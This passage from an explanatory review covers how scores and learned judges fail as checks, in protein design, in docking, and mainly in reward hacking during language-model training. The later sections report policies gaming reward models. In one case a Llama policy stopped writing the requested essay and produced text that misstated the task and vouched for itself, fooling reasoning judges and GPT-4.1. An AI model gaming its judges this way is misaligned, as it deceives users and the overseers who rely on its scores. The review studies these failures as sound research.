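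A larger experiment gives some evidence of how a score performs after designers have used it for selection. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) describes campaigns in which Anthropic's AI models chose and ran the design software. The models ranked candidates mainly by the combined confidence of three predictors and delivered 30 designs per target in each campaign. Of 1,320 designs against 15 targets, 354 (27%) bound, compared with 49% of the designs ranked first.

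Shanehsazzadeh used average precision to measure how well the scores separated binders from non-binders. It is computed by ranking the designs by score, finding the fraction that bound among the designs from the top of the list down to each binder, and averaging those fractions. If two of four designs bind and they rank first and third, the average precision is (1 + 2/3)/2, or 0.83. A random ranking would have averaged 0.31 on these targets. The three predictors used in selection reached 0.52, and seven others not used in the ranking score reached 0.57.

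Some of that difference could come from using seven predictors instead of three. But Shanehsazzadeh notes that the selection scores should be expected to look worse after selection, because every delivered design had already scored well on the three predictors and the remaining differences between their scores were small. A filter can therefore be useful for choosing designs but a poor predictor of which chosen ones will work.

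The scores also did little to predict the failure of a whole campaign. None of the 90 designs against the bacterial maltose-binding protein bound to it, although a known binder did in the same laboratory's tests. Their median score was about 0.7, compared with 0.72 for the 90 designs against the growth factor VEGF-A, 54 of which bound.

By 2026, researchers could also get working proteins by optimizing sequences directly against a predictor. In *TorchCraft*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) searched against AlphaFold3, a newer version that also handles molecules other than proteins, and did not redesign the sequences afterwards. They found binders in all eight of their laboratory campaigns, four with small proteins and four with fragments of the kind of antibody llamas make. These were selected examples, so they show that the approach can work but don't establish its success rate.

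*TorchCraft* also adds a term to the search that keeps the overall mix of amino acids close to what ProteinMPNN would produce. In two campaigns against one target, designs made with this term yielded more protein than those from the preceding round, which did not use it. According to the paper, a matched comparison is still needed. As with a restraint in refinement, using this term means that a normal mix of amino acids is no longer evidence that a design is sound.

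### Accurate positions and impossible molecules

Docking programs predict where a small molecule, such as a drug, sits in a protein. Researchers test them on complexes whose crystal structures are known, usually by the root-mean-square deviation,

RMSD = √[(1/N) Σ |xi − yi|²]

where N is the number of atoms in the small molecule apart from hydrogens, xi is the predicted position of an atom and yi is its position in the crystal. By convention a prediction, or pose, counts as accurate if the RMSD is no more than 2 Å.

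RMSD measures distance from a measured structure, so it doesn't have a learned judge's errors, but it leaves a lot out. Suppose a program places 24 of 25 atoms perfectly and the last one 5 Å away. The RMSD is 1 Å, which easily counts as accurate, even though the bond to the last atom is more than twice its normal length.

Buttenschoen, Morris and Deane (2023), in *PoseBusters*, wrote a set of tests to catch such mistakes. The tests first check that the program has kept the molecule's formula, bonds and handedness. Others examine its shape and surroundings:

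- Bond lengths and angles may be at most 25% outside their normal limits, and flat rings must be flat to within 0.25 Å.
- Atoms of the molecule may not come too close to each other or to the protein, much as in the clashscore, and at most 7.5% of the molecule's volume may overlap with the protein.
- The molecule's strain energy may be at most 100 times the average for 50 relaxed shapes of the same molecule.

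These limits are lenient. An earlier study had suggested a strain limit of 7, and Buttenschoen and colleagues set theirs so that nearly all real crystal structures pass. They then tested five neural networks, published between 2021 and 2023, and two classical docking programs, Gold and AutoDock Vina, on a standard set of 85 complexes. The table shows results for three of the networks and both classical programs.

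| Program | Accurate poses | Accurate and passed all tests | Share of accurate poses that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffDock (network) | 61 (72%) | 40 (47%) | 34% |
| TankBind (network) | 50 (59%) | 5 (6%) | 90% |
| Uni-Mol (network) | 38 (45%) | 10 (12%) | 74% |
| Gold (classical) | 57 (67%) | 54 (64%) | 5% |
| AutoDock Vina (classical) | 49 (58%) | 48 (56%) | 2% |

DiffDock was the best program by RMSD alone, but both classical programs did better than it when poses also had to pass the physical tests. Among the networks, TankBind often got a molecule's handedness wrong, while Uni-Mol often got bond lengths wrong.

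Another problem with the set was that the networks had trained on many of its complexes. On 308 newer complexes, only 12% of DiffDock's poses were accurate and passed every test, compared with more than half for the classical programs. Even a newer complex is a weak test if its protein closely resembles one in the training data. For proteins that shared less than 30% of their sequence with any protein in the main training collection, the networks produced almost no poses that were both accurate and physically valid.

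Buttenschoen and colleagues also tried to repair the poses by using a standard physics program to move the small molecule to a lower energy while the protein stayed still. Many more of the networks' poses then passed, and some also moved closer to the crystal position. One of Uni-Mol's poses went from an RMSD of 2.0 Å to 1.1 Å. The program did not use the crystal position, so the lower RMSD is independent evidence that the networks had lacked some useful physics. Better PoseBusters results alone would have been weaker evidence, because minimizing the energy also corrects bond lengths and collisions, which those tests check.

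The classical programs were built with physical rules: they rotate only bonds that can rotate, and they penalize collisions with the protein. Gold and Vina therefore pass nearly all the tests, but they still put more than 40% of the molecules in the wrong place on the newer complexes. For such programs, the tests mostly confirm that the physical terms are working and hardly distinguish correct positions from wrong ones.

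Developers have since added similar terms to neural networks. Boltz-1x, an open-source predictor released in 2025, steers its output away from collisions and distorted geometry while it generates a pose. As with the Ramachandran plot, passing PoseBusters is therefore weaker evidence for such a system than it was for DiffDock. The tests can still catch cases where the steering fails, but whether the pose is in the right place has to come from other evidence. (The ranking of programs in the table is also out of date, since AlphaFold3 overtook the classical ones on the newer complexes in 2024.)

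### What each check shares with the score

A second predictor is usually trained on much of the same data as the first. Even ProteinMPNN, which rescued the ring proteins, was trained on the same public archive as AlphaFold2, according to Dauparas (2022). It helped because it had learned a different task. AlphaFold2 predicts a structure for any sequence it receives, even an absurd one, while ProteinMPNN proposes sequences that resemble those of real proteins with similar backbones. Designers may therefore gain more from a second network trained on a different task than from one built by a different developer.

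Physical rules depend much less on the archive and can add information even to good predictors. *Predicting Experimental Success in De Novo Binder Design*, a meta-analysis of 3,766 laboratory-tested designs, found that the best single predictors of success were AlphaFold3's confidence scores for the interface between binder and target. Combining such scores with an estimate of binding energy and a measure of how well the two surfaces fit together improved the predictions further. But a rule covers only what its writers thought to include, and a designer can easily build it into the search.

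A laboratory measurement shares nothing with the predictor except the sequence being tested, and it can be made on any protein, regardless of what designed it. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported laboratory evidence of binding to five targets by proteins that general-purpose models had designed using reasoning and code.

Laboratories also make mistakes, so Shanehsazzadeh sent designs to two of them. Both laboratories passed the target over designs fixed to a sensor, but they produced the proteins by different methods. They agreed on 89% of the 1,235 designs that both measured. Since most designs do not bind, chance would have produced agreement on roughly 62%. Some disagreements came from a change in the liquid that looked like binding. One design against a virus protein gave such a signal in one laboratory, but it gave the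 same signal with an unrelated protein and none in the other laboratory. A sixteenth target clumped, so neither laboratory could tell whether its 120 designs bound.

An assay also measures only one property. Shanehsazzadeh's team did not solve any structures or test whether the binders did anything useful, so a design could count as a success even if it attached to the wrong part of its target. *Validation and analysis of 12,000 AI-driven CAR-T designs* describes a competition with a more demanding test, in which immune cells carrying a design had to multiply in response to a protein found on some cancer cells. Of 12,000 designs, 707 passed, and the teams' success rates ranged from 0.6% to 38.4%.

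Laboratory results stop being an independent check on a score once designers use them to improve it. *Designing Protein Structures from Natural Language* (2026) mentions an AlphaFold2 filter whose thresholds came from experimental success rates. The developers of a newer design method, Complexa, then adopted that filter as their computational measure of success. The same paper pools 5,227 laboratory-tested designs to calibrate such scores, including 1,189 from campaigns that Shanehsazzadeh had published two months earlier. Those 1,189 results can't independently test a filter calibrated on them. An independent test requires new designs, and someone has to make and measure those proteins, whereas the four predictors in the paper took 2 to 9 seconds per design.

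## A second judge that watches the training judge

The closest equivalent to a laboratory test for a chatbot's answers is to ask people which ones they prefer, but that is too slow and expensive to repeat throughout training. Researchers who study reward hacking therefore often use a second learned judge, instead of people, as the reference judge.

### A gold judge and its smaller copies

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, designed the experiment that much of the later work follows. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which OpenAI had trained on human comparisons, and treated its scores as the truth. They called it the gold model. The experiment then imitated real training, with the gold model in the place of the human raters:

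1. A policy wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the gold model marked the better answer in each pair. This gave 100,000 comparisons.
2. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the comparisons and kept the rest to measure how well these models had learned.
3. They optimized a policy against one of the small models, either by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning.
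4. The gold model scored the resulting answers. Its scores had no effect on the optimization.

As optimization went on, the small model's score kept rising, but the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. To compare runs, the researchers measured how far each policy had moved from its starting point with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = average of ln[π(y) / π₀(y)]

where π(y) and π₀(y) are the probabilities of an answer y under the optimized and the original policy, and the average runs over answers from the optimized one. For best-of-n, they used the formula KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that two simple curves fitted the gold score:

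best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

The score is 0 for the original policy, and one unit is one standard deviation of the gold scores. The coefficient α describes the initial gain, and β describes the loss that builds up later. Both must be fitted separately for each method.

For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, 16 answers give a d of 1.35 and a gold score of 0.99. The gold score peaks at 1.25 when d = α/(2β) = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers. With 60,000 answers it is down to 1.16, and it would take about 200 billion to bring it back to 0. In this example, most of the benefit comes from the first few answers, and the decline after the peak is slow. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results only up to n = 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the curve predicted the results well.

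For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1). Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-n did for the same improvement, so equal values of d do not represent equal amounts of optimization in the two methods. Gao and colleagues also tried the usual penalty for drifting from the starting point. It stopped the policy earlier on the same curve but did not raise the gold score at any given distance, though they warn that this may depend on their settings.

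Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their policies lost less. More comparisons helped too, but the pattern was less clear, and with fewer than about 2,000 the small models were hardly better than chance. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, took up the question of data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. In a simplified setting where true quality follows a normal distribution, they proved that the gain cannot exceed

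σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of true quality, K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If K is large and p is 1, raising M from 600 to 300,000 increases this limit by only 37%. Their experiments covered the same range of M, and the best gold score did grow about that slowly. (For their smallest reward models, √ln M explained 99.2% of the variation and plain ln M explained 99.0%, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth.) A developer who collects more comparisons can therefore afford to let the policy drift further, but not by much.

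Reward and gold score still diverge in current training. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a policy trained on medical questions reached its best gold score around step 240 and then got worse, while its training reward kept rising.

Such experiments treat the gold model's scores as the truth only by convention. Gao and colleagues print the answers that best-of-n chose for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 answers to choose from, the small model picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100, it picked a description of a tornado, which had a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes damaging vehicles, which had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. One riddle proves little, but it illustrates a limit of the design that the researchers acknowledge. A falling gold score shows that the two models disagree, but the experiment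 can't detect when both are wrong about the same answer.

### Why an imperfect judge need not cause a decline

A judge can be inaccurate without ever making the selected answers worse. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, give a short proof for best-of-n. Suppose the judge's score P and the true quality G together follow a normal distribution, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and have a correlation of ρ. Then

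G = ρP + √(1 − ρ²) Z

where Z is the part of quality that the judge cannot see, and is independent of P. Choosing the answer with the highest P does nothing to Z, which still averages 0. The expected quality of the winner is therefore ρ times the expected highest score. A perfect judge, with ρ = 1, would gain the whole of that amount, so an imperfect judge gains a fraction ρ of what was possible.

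In the first section's example of a judge whose errors vary as much as quality does, ρ is 0.71. With 16 answers to choose from, a perfect judge would gain 1.77 and this judge gains 1.25. This judge would need nearly 100 answers to match the perfect judge's gain. As long as ρ is positive, adding answers always increases the expected gain, because the expected highest score keeps growing with n.

Gao and colleagues had derived a closely related formula and saw that it could not explain their results, since their gold scores did fall. They attributed most of the fall to answers unlike those the small model had learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, a reward model may learn that longer is always better. Selection then pushes the policy towards lengths at which this is no longer true. The correlation among ordinary answers is therefore a poor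 guide to the correlation among the unusual answers that selection favours.

Reddy and Karmakar found that outside the idealized case, the correlation ρ poorly predicted how much a judge's choices were worth, sometimes overestimating their value and sometimes underestimating it. In an artificial programming task, the choices of a judge with a correlation of about 0.50 among 4,096 programs were worth only 32% as much as those of an exact checker. Some language-model judges had a correlation of only about 0.12, yet their choices among 32 candidates were worth 74% as much, because they were good at ranking a correct program first despite predicting quality poorly in general. Using rank correlation and the actual distribution of quality reduced the median prediction error for the language-model judges to about 4%.

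### The top of the ranking

Best-of-n uses only the top of a judge's ranking, and *Whether or Where?* by Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) builds a test on that fact. Let u be an answer's position in the ranking, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest, and let Q(u) be the average true quality of answers at that position. The expected quality of the winner among n answers is

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du

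The factor n uⁿ⁻¹ is the probability density of the winner's position, and it concentrates near 1 as n grows. The chance that the winner comes from the top fraction δ of answers is 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ. For n = 64, there is a 47% chance that it comes from the top 1%. V(n) can fall only if Q decreases somewhere, and where Q starts to decrease determines how large n must be before V(n) falls. The rare trick in the first section sat in the top 0.5% of the ranking, so it did little harm in a search through 16 answers but dominated a search through 1,000.

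Whether Q turns down depends on how often the judge makes very large errors. If quality has an upper limit and the errors are independent of it, Gui and colleagues show that there are three possibilities:

- With normally distributed errors, the winner's quality keeps rising towards the limit. Very large errors are so rare that an extreme score almost always needs a good answer as well.
- With errors whose probability falls off exponentially (a Laplace distribution), quality rises and then levels off.
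- With heavy-tailed errors, quality eventually returns to the average of unselected answers. An error of 20 is then hardly rarer than an error of 19, so an extreme score is almost no evidence that the answer itself was good.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, had proved a similar result for policy training with a KL penalty. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies can get an arbitrarily high reward while staying very close to the original policy and being no better. They examined two open reward models and found no clear sign of heavy tails. But they thought errors probably do depend on quality in practice, which would break an assumption behind the reassuring half of the theory. Gui and colleagues show that if the judge's errors vary most on the worst answers, even normally distributed errors can make the winner worse than an answer picked at random.

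They then looked for such failures in public data, with 13 reward models, five kinds of task and 32 answers to each prompt. The tasks had checkable answers, so true quality meant whether an answer was correct. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the four top-ranked answers were correct at least as often as the average answer. All six exceptions were on the same programming benchmark. With one reward model, accuracy was highest when it chose between two programs and 5.9 percentage points lower when it chose among 32. With three others, accuracy fell as soon as there was more than one program to choose from. The test predicted where a cap on n would help, but an ordinary measure of ranking accuracy did about as well.

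These results are fairly reassuring for best-of-n with small n, but less informative about reinforcement learning. A trick that appears in one answer in 200 would be missing from 85% of pools of 32 answers, but once a policy produces it during training, each round makes it more common. The test also requires knowing the true quality of the top-ranked answers. A developer who used a gold judge's scores instead would learn only where the two judges disagree.

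### Judges that reason

In 2022, Gao and colleagues did not think their models could actively manipulate a reward model, and they warned that their curves might not hold for policies that could. In March 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues reported something like this manipulation by a fairly small policy in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*.

Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. It gave about 164,000 answers a score from 0 to 9. The researchers used these scores to train judges from Qwen3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and avoided Qwen3 as the gold judge so that it would not favour its own relatives. They made two kinds of training judge:

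- A non-reasoning judge learned to output the gold judge's score directly. These had 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.
- A reasoning judge first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its scores. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for matching the scores, with a reward of 1 − (difference)²/81. These had 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

Three policies then trained against these judges for up to 1,200 steps. One was from Meta's Llama family and two were from Qwen, and they had 4 to 8 billion parameters. The gold judge scored each policy during training on 1,000 reserved prompts.

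Training with the non-reasoning judges gave the same result as in 2022. Most policies eventually got the maximum score of 9 from their training judge, even on the reserved prompts, while their gold scores collapsed. A larger judge raised the peak gold score and delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. A KL penalty did not prevent it either, at any of the four strengths the researchers tried with the largest judge.

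With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold score rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly, to a very high level. Anyone watching only the two scores would have concluded that the reasoning judges had solved the problem.

When the researchers read the answers, they found that the Llama policy had stopped doing what users asked and was writing text aimed at the judge. This text misrepresented what the task allowed and vouched for the quality of the response. When asked for an essay of at least 350 words on habits for success, the policy produced no essay, and the gold judge gave the response 9 out of 9. The researchers inspected more than 100 answers, and the policy used the same strategy in all of them. They had already instructed the gold judge to give very low marks to text written to win a high score, because they had seen such attempts in earlier trials. They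 rewrote the instructions several times to target this strategy, but the gold judge still gave it high scores.

It also worked on a different judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, in Arena-Hard, a public benchmark on which a language model compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. The Llama policy scored 89.6% in creative writing against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. That put the 8-billion-parameter policy ahead of much larger models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5, and just behind OpenAI's o3. On the benchmark's harder prompts, many of them about software or mathematics, it scored 39.1%.

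Another Llama policy was trained against a reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs, as Arena-Hard does. The policy scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on the harder prompts, second only to o3 on both. Its answers contained false statements about what the user had requested, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat these statements as true and rate the other answer lower.

### Reserved but not independent

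The gold judge in this experiment was not a strong criterion by Kleywegt and Jones's definition, because information from it had reached the policy indirectly. It was still a clean test by the standards of most machine learning, since it never supplied a reward to any policy and the prompts it scored were new. The information passed through the training judges, which all learned from the gold judge's scores and in some cases also from its reasoning. If an argument can get the gold judge to accept a bad answer, a judge that imitates its reasoning may accept the same answer for the same reasons. The policy can then discover the weakness by training against the imitator. The link was different in the MsbA crystals, where repeated molecules connected the working and test reflections, but in both cases fitting one set of numbers also improved the other.

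Liu and colleagues ran several comparisons relevant to this explanation. All the judges in the table learned from the gold judge's scores, and the second column lists what else each one received from it. An agreement of 100 means the training judge always matches the gold judge.

| Training judge | Also received from the gold judge | Agreement | Final gold score of policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, non-reasoning | Nothing | 87.8 | Low |
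| 14 billion, non-reasoning | A list of criteria for each prompt | 89.7 | Low |
| 4 billion, reasoning | Nothing | 85.1 | Low |
| 8 billion, reasoning | Nothing | 86.0 | Low |
| 4 billion, reasoning | Its written reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| 8 billion, reasoning | Its written reasoning | 89.3 | High |

Agreement with the gold judge on ordinary answers does not explain the last column. The judge with the best agreement, at 89.7, led to reward hacking that showed up in the gold judge's scores, while one with 85.9 led to policies that got high gold scores they did not deserve. The two judges with 4 billion parameters give the clearest comparison. Both reasoned, both learned from the same scores, and their agreement differed by less than a point, but only the policies trained against the judge that had imitated the gold judge's reasoning got high gold scores.

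Other results fit the same pattern. Policies trained against an ordinary Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, which had not been trained on the gold judge's output, soon earned high rewards from it, but their gold scores hardly improved. But imitating the gold judge was not always enough. Policies trained against the smallest reasoning judge still declined, though less severely than those trained against its non-reasoning counterpart. Some policies also declined when their judges had learned from a short version of the gold judge's reasoning, which was only about 40 tokens long, compared with an average of nearly 1,000 for the full version.

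Liu and colleagues read these comparisons as showing that detailed supervision from the gold judge makes a training judge more effective. That is correct if the aim is to score well with the gold judge. If the aim is to produce good essays, the same comparisons show that the gold judge was most useful as a warning when the training judge resembled it least.

### Why GPT-4.1 was fooled too

The answers also fooled GPT-4.1, which is a problem for this explanation because GPT-4.1 supplied no scores or reasoning to the training judges. If the gold judge failed only because the policy was trained against judges that had learned from it, GPT-4.1 should have rejected the answers.

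The strategy may exploit a weakness that many language models share, such as a tendency to accept what a text claims about its own task. The gold judge's reasoning may then have mattered because it made the training judge more careful. A crude judge has many flaws that are easy to exploit, and a policy that finds one does not need to search further. A careful judge may lack those flaws, so the policy keeps searching until it finds a trick that works on careful judges in general. On this account, a better training judge selects for deception that works on more judges, with or without leakage from the gold judge.

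The evidence does not settle which account is right, and both may be partly true. The two Qwen policies also earned high gold scores but did much worse than the Llama policy on Arena-Hard, which suggests that some of what they learned was specific to the gold judge. The first Llama policy's 39.1% on the harder prompts is only weak evidence for the same conclusion, because it is still far more than an honest policy of that size would be likely to get. A much larger model built on Llama, with 70 billion parameters, scored 8.2% on those prompts.

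GPT-4.1 was also not very distant from gpt-oss-120b, since OpenAI made both. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a judge tends to mark a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake, and that some judges considerably overrated models from their own developer. Choosing a judge from another company may not be enough, because Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that errors were also correlated across developers, and more strongly among the most accurate judges. This correlation also limits the value of a panel of judges.

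As far as anyone can tell from the published experiment, GPT-4.1 meets Kleywegt and Jones's definition, which concerns what went into building a model, but it still failed as a check. A reserved reflection has its own random error, whereas two language models can share a weakness without any contact between them, as the two judges did in the first section's example of invented citations. A developer choosing a reference judge therefore has to consider both whether any information passed between it and the training judge and whether the two are likely to make the same mistakes.

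To separate the two explanations, an experiment could train the judges on one model's reasoning, then have that model, equally capable models from several other developers, and people score the policies' answers. If only the first model overrates the answers, the cause is leakage. If all the models overrate them and the people do not, the cause is a weakness the models share, and another language model is the wrong kind of check. When the researchers read 100 answers themselves, they needed no special expertise to notice that the essay was missing, so other people would probably notice too.

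## Rubric training checked by a panel of judges

A developer who distrusts any single gold judge can use several judges from different companies and look at where they agree. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used a panel of three judges, which never supplied a reward, to check policies trained on medical and scientific questions. The panel found reward hacking that the training scores did not show. However, it graded answers against the same criteria as the training judge, and its members probably shared some mistakes.

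### Rewards from a list of criteria

Many useful answers, such as medical advice, have no single correct form that a program could check. For such tasks, developers often prepare a rubric for each prompt, which is a list of criteria with a weight for each. A learned judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is

R = Σ wᵢgᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and gᵢ is 1 if the judge considers it met and 0 if not. (Some rubrics also list undesirable features, and an answer earns their weight by avoiding them.) Separate verdicts are easier to inspect than one overall score. But because the weights simply add up, an answer that misses a critical criterion can make up the loss by meeting easier ones, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out.

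Mahmoud and colleagues trained a Qwen policy with 7 billion parameters on about 12,500 medical prompts or about 19,800 scientific ones. They trained on each subject twice, changing only the training judge. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model. The strong judge was gpt-oss-120b, which was also the gold judge in the previous section. The reference panel was OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

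Before training, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both subjects. The weak judge agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and most of its mistakes were lenient. In science, it wrongly credited 19.8% of all criteria and wrongly rejected 4.4%.

### The exploitation rate

A lenient judge gives undeserved credit from the start, so a count of all its errors would mix those errors with the effects of training. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore looked only at changes. Every 25 training steps, they had the policy answer 300 reserved prompts and found the criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited at the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

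exploitation rate = (weight newly credited and rejected by the whole panel) / (weight newly credited)

Suppose a prompt asks how to treat a sprained ankle, and its rubric has five criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Training judge, step 100 | Training judge, step 125 | Panel members who accept it at step 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends rest and cooling | 5 | Met | Met | 3 |
| Says when to see a doctor, and why | 5 | Met | Met | 0 |
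| Lists three signs of a fracture | 5 | Not met | Met | 3 |
| Explains why to avoid heat at first | 3 | Not met | Met | 0 |
| Uses plain language | 2 | Not met | Met | 1 |

The training reward rises from 0.5 to 1. The training judge newly credits the last three criteria, which have a total weight of 10. Of these, the whole panel rejects only the one about heat, which has a weight of 3, so the exploitation rate is 30%. The whole panel also rejects the advice about seeing a doctor, but this doesn't count as exploitation because the training judge had already credited it at step 100. Plain language doesn't count either, because one panel member accepts it.

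Under the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The training reward climbed steeply in both subjects, but the reward based on the panel's verdicts levelled off. In medicine, the panel reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and was 0.36 at step 450. Under the strong judge, the exploitation rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Larger policies, with 14 or 32 billion parameters, received higher panel rewards, but their exploitation rate under the weak judge also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

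A rising exploitation rate does not by itself prove that a policy is getting worse. Once a policy has made the improvements it can make, little of the new credit is deserved, so the judge's ordinary errors make up more of it even if the policy has found no new trick. Better evidence of harm comes from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, which played no part in training. The policy trained under the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. Under the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still 0.316 at step 450. (Mahmoud and colleagues ran each combination of subject and judge only once, so chance differences between runs could explain part of the gap.)

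They also collected 53,447 cases of undeserved credit from the four runs and sorted them by the kind of mistake the training judge had made:

- In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them, for example by listing two signs of a fracture instead of three.
- In 35%, the judge credited something the answer never stated, usually because the rest of the answer seemed to imply it.
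- In 29%, the answer was on the right topic or contained a related idea, but did not make the specific point required.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of types was nearly the same for both judges, in both subjects and throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this to mean that the mistakes come from limits of rubric grading in general. The sorting may have made the mix look more uniform than it was, since GPT-5.4 described every case and a smaller related model assigned the categories. If Mahmoud and colleagues are right, the panel members must sometimes make these mistakes too, and the count leaves out any answer that even one of them wrongly credits.

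### A signal from the policy's own probabilities

Running three frontier models on every criterion at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a warning that needs no judge. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions and had it write ten answers to each prompt. Then they computed how probable the same policy found those answers with and without the rubric in view:

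Δ = average of [ln π(y | prompt) − ln π(y | prompt and rubric)]

The average is over tokens, which are words or parts of words. A Δ of −0.5 means each token is typically about 0.6 times as probable without the rubric as with it. Δ moves towards zero as the policy learns through training to write what the rubric rewards even when it can't see the rubric.

In all four runs, Δ rose and fell with the panel's reward, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The training judge's reward was at or near its maximum at the last checkpoint of every run, so it did not indicate when to stop training. For the two weak-judge runs, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel grade the answers written with the rubric in view, and ruled out the possibility that Δ moved towards zero because those answers got worse. In medicine, those answers scored between 0.75 and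 0.83 throughout, about twice the policy's highest score without the rubric.

Because Δ involves no judge, a policy can't raise it just by finding answers that a lenient judge accepts. But Δ depends on the rubric, so it misses whatever the rubric misses.

### What the rubric leaves out

To look for those blind spots, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare answers from the medical policy trained under the strong judge with answers from the same model before training. When the panel used the rubric, it preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. When the same three models judged without the rubric, they preferred the untrained policy on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

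| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

One possible explanation is the composition of the rubrics. About 90% of their weight went to things an answer should contain, such as facts, warnings and good formatting, and less than 9% went to being correct or leaving things out. Rubric writers can easily list facts that belong in an answer, but would struggle to list every way it could be wrong, rambling or misleading. During training, the average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to about 5,800, and the number of incorrect claims also rose. Longer answers met more of the criteria about content, but meeting the criteria about errors and omissions was almost uncorrelated with length. These are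 correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not test the explanation by training on a more balanced rubric.

A panel that grades with the same rubric will miss whatever the rubric omits, however accurate or varied its members are. If a rubric lists five symptoms and has no criterion for false statements, three careful judges will all give full marks to an answer with those five symptoms and two invented ones. HealthBench shares part of this weakness, since about three quarters of its weight also goes to things an answer should contain. It detected the decline under the weak judge, but its score for the strong-judge policy rose by nearly half, even though judges without a rubric rated that policy's answers to the same prompts slightly worse than the untrained model's.

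The judges' verdict without a rubric is also open to question, because they were told to pay special attention to factual errors and to mark down a long list with several mistakes, which favours short answers. No human raters compared the two policies, so the size of the decline is uncertain. Still, the same judges rated the policies with and without the rubric, so the comparison shows that the result depends heavily on the criteria. A better training judge also reduced the decline. In medicine, with GPT-5.4 as the only rater, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 after training with the strong one.

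### How many judges a panel is worth

Even with a perfect rubric, a panel is only as good as the independence of its members' errors. Suppose each of k judges makes an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of φ. The variance of the average error is

(1/k²) [kσ² + k(k − 1)φσ²] = σ² [1 + (k − 1)φ] / k

With m independent judges it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

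m = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

The effective number of judges equals the size of the panel if φ is 0 and is one if φ is 1. In between, adding judges cannot raise it above 1/φ. Statisticians have long used the same formula for surveys that question several people from the same household or town, whose answers tend to be alike.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine models from seven developers. Each judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled every pair, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with their most common answer. The average error correlation was 0.391, so the effective number was

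9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18

and no number of similar judges could raise it above 2.6.

The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of pairs, and its best single member on 71.8%. The majority of nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been right on about 94%. All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about one unanimous verdict in 5,000.

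Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. Kohli therefore repeated the calculation on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, and the effective number rose only to 2.67. On a different task, choosing the better of two answers, it was 1.99. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Choosing one judge from each developer did not help either, and in each of the three most similar pairs, the two judges came from different developers.

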